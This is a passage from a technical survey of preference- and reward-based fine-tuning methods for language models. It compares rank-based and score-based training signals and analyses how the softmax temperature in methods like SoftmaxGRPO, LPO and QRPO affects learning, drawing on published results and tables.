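Letting tied answers share their average advantage solves this, but it also removes most of what distinguishes GOPO from GRPO. In a group of eight, the advantages of right and wrong answers then always differ by 2.29, which is the same as GRPO without its division by the standard deviation and with advantages multiplied by 2.29. With the division, the difference is 2.0 when half the answers are right and 3.0 when only one is. For pass-or-fail tasks, the choice between ranks and scores therefore depends on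 whether questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong should receive extra weight.

### Four scored responses or one pair

The experiments with InfoNCA and NCA seem to support training on scores. In 2024, Chen and colleagues, who developed both methods, trained a 7B model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions. Each instruction has four responses from different language models, which GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10. The standard DPO run paired the best response with a random one of the other three. Of two further runs, one used three of the six possible pairs and the other used all six.

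| Method | Signal | MT-Bench (GPT-4's rating) | AlpacaEval (%) | People's preference over DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO | One pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO | Best against each other response | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO | All six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | Four scores | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | Four scores | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

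InfoNCA did best on both automatic benchmarks. It also stayed slightly closer to the starting model than ordinary DPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.47 against 0.53, so its lead isn't explained by moving further from that model. But GPT-4 both supplied the training scores and graded the benchmarks, which may favour a method that follows those scores closely. When people judged the answers, DPO with three pairs did about as well as InfoNCA and NCA.

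Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the extra responses, and another of their experiments supports this. They kept the best response for each instruction and varied how many others InfoNCA used. With one other response, InfoNCA scored 7.38 on MT-Bench, almost the same as DPO's 7.34, and with three others it scored 7.63.

The scores may have contributed even less than this suggests, because at InfoNCA's default reward temperature, the target contains little information beyond which response is best. Someone with only rankings could train it in almost the same way.

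Another test shows how much the loss can matter when the signal stays the same. Chen and colleagues trained models with DPO and with a pairwise version of NCA on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems where each pair records only which response is better, so neither method used scores. For the 7B model, the average result on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks was 25.5 with DPO and 35.7 with NCA. For a larger model, it was 50.1 with DPO and 57.9 with NCA. NCA stops the preferred response from becoming less likely, which probably helps when that response is a correct solution. If a comparison changes both the loss and the signal, readers could easily attribute a difference like this to the use of scores.

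### Quantile rewards

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) use ranks to calculate Z, the sum in the solution of the KL-penalised objective. DPO avoids calculating Z by comparing two responses. Estimating Z from the raw scores is impractical in ordinary settings. They calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples for normally distributed scores and a β of 0.1.

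Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with a quantile q, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. For responses from the reference policy itself, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if there are no ties. Z is then the average of exp(q/β) over that range, which has an exact value:

Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

The method can therefore set a target for each response's implicit reward, q − β log Z, and train with the squared error. When β is 0.1, the target is zero at a quantile of 0.77, so training raises the probability of responses above that quantile and lowers it for those below. The best possible response should become 10 times as likely as under the reference policy, and a median one about a fifteenth as likely.

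Matrenok and colleagues call a response's quantile an absolute signal because the response doesn't have to be paired with another to have one. But quantiles depend only on the order of the scores. Training with QRPO still has a finite stopping point, unlike training with DPO or a Plackett-Luce loss on a single ranking.

They compared it with three other methods. REBEL trains on pairs of responses and makes the difference between their implicit rewards match the difference between their scores. SimPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for response length. All the methods used the ArmoRM reward model in the chat tests. The first four columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last shows the share of tests that an 8B Llama model's programs passed.

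| Method | Uses | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Order | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | Order | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | Score gaps | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | Quantiles | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

REBEL is the only method here that uses the size of the gaps between scores, and it never clearly beat DPO. It did worse even on LeetCode, where running the tests gives an exact score. This result is some of the best evidence that ranking alone can be enough, since each method had the same tuning budget of 225 trained models. However, REBEL also replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which may have hurt its results.

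QRPO had the best or joint-best win rate in every chat test, although its lead was clear only for Llama. Its quantiles were very rough, because the best models used one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference response, the quantile shows only whether the training response scored at least as high.

Matrenok and colleagues suggest that converting scores to preferences also causes length bias. In their best Llama models on Magpie-Air, DPO and SimPO gave longer responses higher implicit rewards, while QRPO and REBEL didn't. They conjecture that ArmoRM's scores correct for length and that binary preferences lose this correction. But QRPO also discards the gaps between scores, and with a single reference response it keeps no more information than a comparison. More likely, the difference arises because QRPO and REBEL have finite targets, whereas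 DPO and SimPO can keep increasing the gap between two responses' implicit rewards.

### When errors in a reward help or harm

Choi and colleagues' case for ranks assumes that a reward model's order is its most useful part. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a reward can have the right order and still train a model slowly. They analyse policy gradient in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. If the outputs don't share features, the log-probability of an output, up to a constant shared by all outputs, changes at the rate

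probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the rest have a reward of −1. Training then pushes up the mediocre output about 26 times as strongly as the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time if the best one's initial probability is low enough.

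Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −0.9. The order is still correct, but the best output now gets the stronger push. This error helps because it steers the model away from the mediocre output. With evenly spaced ranks, in a very large group where tied outputs share a rank, the push on the mediocre output would still be about 21 times as strong as the push on the best one.

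A wrong reward has little influence on training if the output is very unlikely. The same is true if the wrong reward stays below the policy's average reward, unless the output is actually the best one. But a bad output with a moderately high reward can do harm even if it ranks below the best one, because training may stall around it.

Shang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts how well it trains a language model. They trained four small models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model, which stood in for the true reward. The correlation between ranking accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Ignoring errors below the policy's average usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4. This weakens the case for GOPO a little, since a reward model that ranked more accurately wasn't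 reliably better to train on. But these runs trained on scores, and accuracy might predict improvement better if training used only ranks. Repeating the experiment with GOPO would test its central assumption.

A more detailed reward can also make training worse. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7B Qwen3 model on prompts with two extra requirements. One version of the reward gave half a point for each requirement that the response met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the requirements were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. However, partial credit sometimes succeeded where the stricter reward failed. Converting the partial scores to ranks would not remove the risk, because a response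 that meets only the easy requirement still ranks above one that meets neither.

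## Temperature experiments on language models

None of the comparisons between ranks and scores in language models varied the reward temperature τ. Other researchers have varied it over a wider range than GDRO's, but mostly on problems with pass-or-fail checkers. These checkers give only two possible scores, with one gap between them, so there is no relative spacing for τ to preserve or distort. Instead, τ controls how strongly training favours right answers over wrong ones and how much hard questions count compared with easy ones.

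### The temperature hidden in GRPO

Qu and colleagues interpret GRPO's division as a choice of temperature, and they extend this interpretation to several related methods. In all of them, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, usually divided by some number. When the current policy has just produced the group, the policy gradient is exactly a step towards the softmax of these advantages. Subtracting the mean doesn't change a softmax, so the target is q, with the divisor as τ.

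GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so its τ is that standard deviation. Dr.GRPO, a variant that leaves out this division, has a τ of 1. MaxRL, another variant, divides by the mean score, which is the share of right answers when the checker is pass-or-fail. The table shows the targets for a group of eight answers, two of them right.

| Method | τ | Advantages (right, wrong) | Target for each right answer | Target for each wrong answer | Both right answers together |
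|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 1 | +0.75, −0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 48% |
| GRPO | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 77% |
| MaxRL | 0.25 | +3.00, −1.00 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 95% |

If six of the eight answers are right, GRPO's τ is again 0.43, but MaxRL's rises to 0.75. MaxRL's targets are therefore sharpest on the hardest questions.

The policy gradient matches the target exactly only for the first update on a group. Qu and colleagues' method, Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO), keeps fitting the model to the target after that. Its forward version minimises the same cross-entropy as a single stage of GDRO. Its reverse version minimises the KL divergence from the model's distribution over the group to the target, and its first update is identical to the policy gradient's. When the researchers allowed only one update per batch on a number puzzle, the reverse version's training curves were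 nearly identical to GRPO's, as expected from the proof.

The main experiments paired each of the three policy-gradient methods with LPO at the same τ. Training covered number puzzles, mathematics, programming and geometry, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The forward and reverse versions of LPO each had higher average accuracy during training than the policy gradient in 13 of the 15 pairings. On pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, the forward version did better than the policy gradient in all 15 pairings and the reverse version did better in 11.

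τ is the same within each pair, so these results show the benefit of fitting the target, not which temperature is best. The final mathematics results allow a rough comparison of temperatures. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks for two Qwen3 models, which scored 22.0% and 33.3% before training.

| Model | Method | τ = 1 | τ = standard deviation | τ = mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Policy gradient | 32.2 | 32.5 | 32.4 |
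| 1.7B | LPO, forward | 33.4 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| 1.7B | LPO, reverse | 32.9 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| 8B | Policy gradient | 49.1 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| 8B | LPO, forward | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| 8B | LPO, reverse | 47.7 | 48.7 | 50.6 |

With LPO, the flattest target came last in all four rows, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Policy gradients showed no clear pattern. Some of the benchmarks have only a few dozen problems, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues conclude that the best temperature depends on the task.

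Two smaller tests are relevant to open questions about GDRO. One removed the comparison within the group, so the model imitated each answer in proportion to its share of the target. Performance dropped severely, which suggests that imitating good outputs is not enough, at least for mathematics. The other varied the group size from 2 to 32 on the number puzzle. LPO kept up with GRPO at every size and had its clearest lead in small groups, whereas GDRO collapsed with groups of two.

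### How the temperature weights hard questions

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, replace GRPO's advantage with

K × qᵢ − 1

where K is the group size and qᵢ is the answer's softmax share. An answer with exactly an average share gets an advantage of zero. This is K times the first push of the softmax loss, but it stays fixed while the model trains on the group, as GRPO's advantages do.

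With a pass-or-fail checker, the effect of τ on a question depends on the pass rate p, the fraction of the model's answers that are right. Before normalising, the softmax gives each right answer a weight of c = exp(1/τ) and each wrong answer a weight of 1. In a large group, the average weight is 1 − p + pc. The advantage is therefore c/(1 − p + pc) − 1 for a right answer and 1/(1 − p + pc) − 1 for a wrong one. Raising the pass rate means moving probability from wrong answers to right ones, so the strength of the update depends on the difference between these advantages:

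(c − 1) / (1 − p + pc)

The expected update is this weight times the gradient of the pass rate p, the direction that raises p fastest. The table compares a hard question with an easy one. GRPO's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Method | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftmaxGRPO, τ = 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.11 | 9.0 |
| SoftmaxGRPO, τ = 0.5 | 3.90 | 0.95 | 4.1 |
| SoftmaxGRPO, τ = 1 | 1.47 | 0.67 | 2.2 |
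| SoftmaxGRPO, τ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.0 |

The effect is weaker in small groups. With eight answers and a τ of 0.1, the weight at a pass rate of 0.1 is about 5.2 instead of 10, mainly because 43% of such groups contain no right answer and so provide no training signal.

As τ falls to zero, SoftmaxGRPO's advantages become exactly those of MaxRL. In large groups, each question's weight then approaches 1/p, where p is its pass rate, and training maximises the logarithm of the pass rate. Going from 1% to 2% therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. At very high temperatures, the advantage approaches the difference between the score and the group's mean score, divided by τ. Every question then has the same weight, and going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 51%.

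The temperature can therefore change which model training favours, even though the checker's scores have no errors and no information about spacing that could be lost. Suppose one model has pass rates of 90% and 10% on two questions, and another has 45% on both. Training favours the first model, which has the higher average, when τ is 10, and the second when τ is 0.1. In the earlier example with graded scores, a low temperature worked against the even-handed strategy because it shrank the one large gap relative to the small ones. With pass-or-fail scores, all gaps are equal, and a low temperature helps the even-handed model.

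A large weight has little effect if the gradient of p is small, which it often is when a question is nearly solved. Hernandez and colleagues therefore measured how the updates were distributed across questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, questions with a pass rate of at least 0.9 contributed 36.4% of the total gradient under GRPO and 10.0% under SoftmaxGRPO. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 from four given numbers, the figures were 9.6% and 5.1%.

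The detailed GSM8K figures are odd, though. SoftmaxGRPO's share was almost eight times GRPO's for pass rates between 0.2 and 0.5, less than a third of GRPO's between 0.5 and 0.7, and two and a half times GRPO's between 0.7 and 0.9. A weight that changes smoothly with p can't produce such jumps by itself. Perhaps some ranges contained few questions, or the same range contained different questions for each model. The Countdown figures follow the predicted pattern much more closely.

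### Graded scores

When scores can take many values, large groups lead SoftmaxGRPO to maximise τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/τ). This quantity lies between the average score and the highest possible one, and it moves towards the highest as τ falls. For normally distributed scores it equals

mean + variance / (2τ)

so a low temperature favours policies with varied results. Take one policy with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another with 0.57 and 0.15. At a τ of 0.5, the first is slightly better by this measure (0.603 against 0.593). At 0.1, the second is clearly better (0.683 against 0.613), although its average output is worse. In small groups with three or more score levels, Hernandez and colleagues prove that the expected update generally isn't the gradient of any single objective.

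Experiments with graded scores used poems and summaries of council meetings. The score measured how much wording a text shared with a reference text, and τ was 0.3. Another language model judged the results. SoftmaxGRPO got 68.0 for poems and 70 for summaries, compared with 54.6 and 62 for GRPO trained on the same scores. On GSM8K, with similar overlap scores, SoftmaxGRPO reached 71.0% and GRPO 64.0%.

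These comparisons changed only the advantage, and they provide evidence on whether the absolute size of the gaps between scores matters. Overlap scores within a group are probably often close together. For scores of 0.73, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70, SoftmaxGRPO at a τ of 0.3 gives the best text an advantage of 0.05, while GRPO gives it 1.34. SoftmaxGRPO therefore learns mostly from groups whose scores differ substantially. That may explain its lead, but SoftmaxGRPO also changes the relative spacing of the advantages, and the researchers did not try other temperatures on the writing tasks. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would be a useful control, because it keeps both the absolute gaps and their relative spacing.

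Hernandez and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the scores. If every score is off by at most δ, an output's share can change by a factor of up to exp(2δ/τ). For a δ of 0.05, this maximum factor is about 1.4 at τ = 0.3 and 2.7 at τ = 0.1.

### A sweep from 0.1 to 10

In the main temperature study, Hernandez and colleagues used exact checkers and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to test seven temperatures and two group sizes. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, where the untrained model scored 23.0% and GRPO with groups of eight reached 73.5%.

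| τ | Accuracy, groups of four | Accuracy, groups of eight | Answer length in tokens, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.4% | 75.8% | 100.2 |
| 0.3 | 74.6% | 75.7% | 102.8 |
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 104.0 |
| 1.0 | 46.1% | 61.1% | 92.7 |
| 1.3 | 53.5% | 63.4% | 96.8 |
| 1.5 | 41.8% | 50.2% | 82.7 |
| 10.0 | 31.7% | 52.5% | 86.8 |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by only about one point, even though in large groups it more than halves the weight on a hard question relative to an easy one. The 75.8% is the best of 14 results, and GRPO had no temperature to tune, so comparing the two may overstate the advantage over GRPO. However, all six runs at 0.5 or below beat GRPO, including those with groups of four.

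On Countdown, the best accuracies were 58.1% with groups of eight at a τ of 0.1 and 57.8% with groups of four at 0.3. GRPO got 57.7%, so the lead could easily come from picking the best of many runs. The lead was larger for a model with 3 billion parameters, at 60.4% against GRPO's 50.9%. Accuracy on Countdown also fell at higher temperatures, and some runs ended with answers of more than 100 tokens or fewer than 30.

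At high temperatures, accuracy doesn't consistently fall as τ rises. On GSM8K, a τ of 1.3 beat 1.0 with both group sizes, and 10 beat 1.5 with groups of eight. The theory doesn't predict this. Among the four high-temperature runs with groups of eight, those with longer answers were more accurate, so the worst runs may be those where the model drifted into short answers. If so, the exact accuracies for τ above 0.5 reflect how badly each run went wrong more than the effect of its temperature.

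### Flat weights or weak advantages

Raising τ in SoftmaxGRPO evens out the weights on hard and easy questions and shrinks all the advantages, eventually in proportion to 1/τ. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the weight is 2.0 at τ = 0.1, 1.5 at τ = 0.5, 0.92 at τ = 1 and 0.10 at τ = 10.

Hernandez and colleagues point out that the step size can absorb a constant factor, but that holds for their simplified theory. Their loss also includes a KL penalty, which doesn't shrink with the advantages. As with GOPO, the optimiser can't cancel a change in the balance between the advantages and the penalty, so raising τ from 0.1 to 10 resembles multiplying the penalty's weight by about 20.

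Even so, the penalty probably isn't the whole explanation. At high temperatures, training approximately maximises the average score with a KL coefficient of βτ. The published settings for the writing tasks use β = 0.001. If the sweep used the same value, βτ would be only 0.01 at τ = 10, and the optimum would still multiply the odds of a right answer by exp(100). The penalty could therefore slow training but would hardly limit the policy it converges to.

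The drop in accuracy doesn't match the drop in the weight on a half-solved question either. With groups of eight, accuracy fell by 14 points as τ rose from 0.5 to 1 and the weight fell by 39%. It fell by only 9 points as τ rose from 1 to 10, although the weight fell by 89%.

Other experiments show that flat weights can train a model well. In Qu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, Dr.GRPO did about as well as GRPO. When two of eight answers are right, Dr.GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, close to the +0.90 and −0.30 that SoftmaxGRPO gives at a τ of 1. Qu and colleagues used different models and no KL penalty, so something in the SoftmaxGRPO set-up, possibly the penalty, may have kept advantages of this size from training the model well.

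Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence because their advantage is SoftmaxGRPO's multiplied by τ, so at high temperatures it approaches the score minus the group's mean instead of fading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and infinity, the last of which is the ordinary policy gradient. Average accuracy was roughly the same at the infinite temperature as at the others, although the 7B model did one or two points better at 0.5. Nothing like the collapse on GSM8K occurred, so flat weights alone probably didn't cause it. Weak advantages or unstable runs are more likely causes.

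The extra factor of τ has the opposite drawback, since it shrinks the advantages at low temperatures. For a question with a pass rate of 0.9, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.125 reduces the weight in a large group from 0.47 to 0.14. Jiang and colleagues observed that the training score rose more slowly as they lowered τ, and they prove that beyond some point a lower τ slows progress on the best output. The proof depends on the factor of τ, without which the best output's advantage would level off at a positive value instead of shrinking towards zero. Each team thus found slow learning at the temperatures where its own formula makes the advantages small.

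The best test would rescale the advantages so that they had the same average size at every temperature. Removing the KL penalty would be a poorer control, because the penalty can also stabilise training. Kaddour used GRPO to train a small model to reverse a sequence, scoring it only at the end. The error rate was 14.5% with the KL penalty and 66.6% without it.

### What a lower temperature gains

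In Jiang and colleagues' temperature study, lower temperatures raised pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is right, by about 5 points. They suggest that ordinary training mostly makes a model repeat solutions it already favours, while a lower temperature helps it find others.

They illustrate this with a task with 100 possible actions. The best action has a reward of 1.0, and the policy starts out concentrated on another with a reward of 0.6. At an infinite temperature, training settled on the inferior action. At a τ of 0.25 or below, the policy escaped and found the best one. Shang and colleagues describe the same trap. A softmax at a low temperature helps because it reduces the inferior action's advantage.

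A similar change appeared on real mathematics problems. The researchers compared the 7B model trained with their method to the same model trained with GRPO, using 1,024 answers per problem. About 8% of the problems went from no right answers with GRPO to a pass rate of up to 0.4 with their method, while 3% moved in the opposite direction. Among the easiest problems, 3% of the total went from always right to mostly right, and 1% moved in the opposite direction. A shift of weight from easy questions to hard ones should produce this pattern. The preferred temperature therefore depends on whether the user will take one answer or can check many.

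### Why a low temperature did not cause collapse

SoftmaxGRPO did best on GSM8K at a τ of 0.1, the lowest value in the sweep, while GDRO's run at 0.025 collapsed. A sharper target can't by itself explain the collapse. With scores of 1 and 0, a τ of 0.1 gives a right answer about 22,000 times the share of a wrong one. In GDRO at 0.025, an image with one fewer wrong letter out of 12 gets only 28 times the share of the other image.

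The pass-or-fail scores may have helped because they produce many ties. If four of eight answers are right, the target spreads equally over those four however low τ goes. With graded scores, a lower τ can concentrate the target on a single image. Extending the language-model sweep below 0.1 would show little, because with pass-or-fail scores the advantages at 0.1 are already almost exactly equal to their values in the limit as τ approaches zero.

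SoftmaxGRPO also generates new answers throughout training. Once the model stops producing a bad answer, that answer no longer appears in any group, and training stops lowering its probability. GDRO trains repeatedly on the same stored images, so it can keep worsening the model's predictions for the worst of them.

Clipping may also matter. It removes the incentive to keep changing a token's probability once it has moved too far from its value when the model produced the answer. GDRO relies on its target to stop the policy from moving further, and a lower τ places that target further from the reference policy. In SoftmaxGRPO, τ affects the advantages but doesn't determine where the policy stops.

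These explanations are all plausible, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. Hernandez and colleagues warn that a low temperature usually requires a larger KL coefficient, tighter clipping or fewer updates per batch, so low temperatures may not be safe for language models in general.

### Temperatures that adapt

τ can also be fixed relative to the spread of the scores instead of in their raw units. *APO* (Wang, 2025) does this by using a softmax of standardised scores with a temperature of 1 as the target. For pass-or-fail groups of eight answers, this corresponds to a raw τ between 0.33, when only one answer is right or only one is wrong, and 0.5, when half are right. SoftmaxGRPO worked well throughout this range, which may be one reason why standardised scores need little tuning.

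Wang kept this temperature fixed and instead varied the measure of distance between model and target, from nearly the forward KL divergence towards the reverse one. Wang trained a 1.7B Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with five methods, some of which adapted the distance measure during training while others kept it fixed. All five led to similar scores. Settings close to the reverse divergence made the model's answers lose their variety without a clear gain in score. Wang suspects that the target was already concentrated on a few right answers, but checking this would require a run with a higher temperature.

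*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model while it searches for a solution to a single problem, so the best result matters more than the average. Its advantages are similar to SoftmaxGRPO's, and it adapts τ separately for each starting point of the search. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), the method chooses τ so that the KL divergence of the target from equal shares is ln 2, about 0.69. If one of eight outputs succeeds, τ is about 0.41 and that output gets 63% of the target. As with V-MPO's limit, the target doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

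Such a limit is especially useful here because the search method divides an output's weight by the average of the other outputs only. SoftmaxGRPO divides by the average over the whole group, so no advantage can exceed K − 1. For a single success among eight outputs, the search method gives an advantage of exp(1/τ) − 1, which is about 22,000 at a τ of 0.1. With the adaptive rule, it is about 11.

No positive τ satisfies the rule when half or more of the outputs in a group tie for the best score, because even a target that ignores all the others is at most ln 2 from equal shares. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* misses this case when it states that exactly one τ satisfies the rule unless all the scores in a group are equal. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), which uses the same rule, searches a limited range of temperatures and keeps the lowest one when it can't reach the required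 distance. It also skips groups in which every output has the same score.

Hernandez and colleagues propose a similar rule but leave testing it to future work. Under their rule, τ is set so that the effective number of outputs equals a chosen value, such as half the group size. If two of eight answers are right, an effective number of four requires a τ of 0.54. If four or more are right, no τ satisfies this rule either.

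Developers may also change the temperature without intending to. Many add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its answers varied. Qu and colleagues show that, for fresh samples, a bonus with weight γ produces the same target as raising τ by γ. Reducing the bonus during training therefore lowers the temperature.

Their mathematics table comes closest to testing adaptive temperatures, since two of its temperatures, the standard deviation and the mean, change from group to group. With LPO, each did better than a fixed τ of 1 for both models. But 1 is the highest of the three temperatures, and the GSM8K sweep suggests that a lower fixed value, such as 0.3, would be a stronger baseline.
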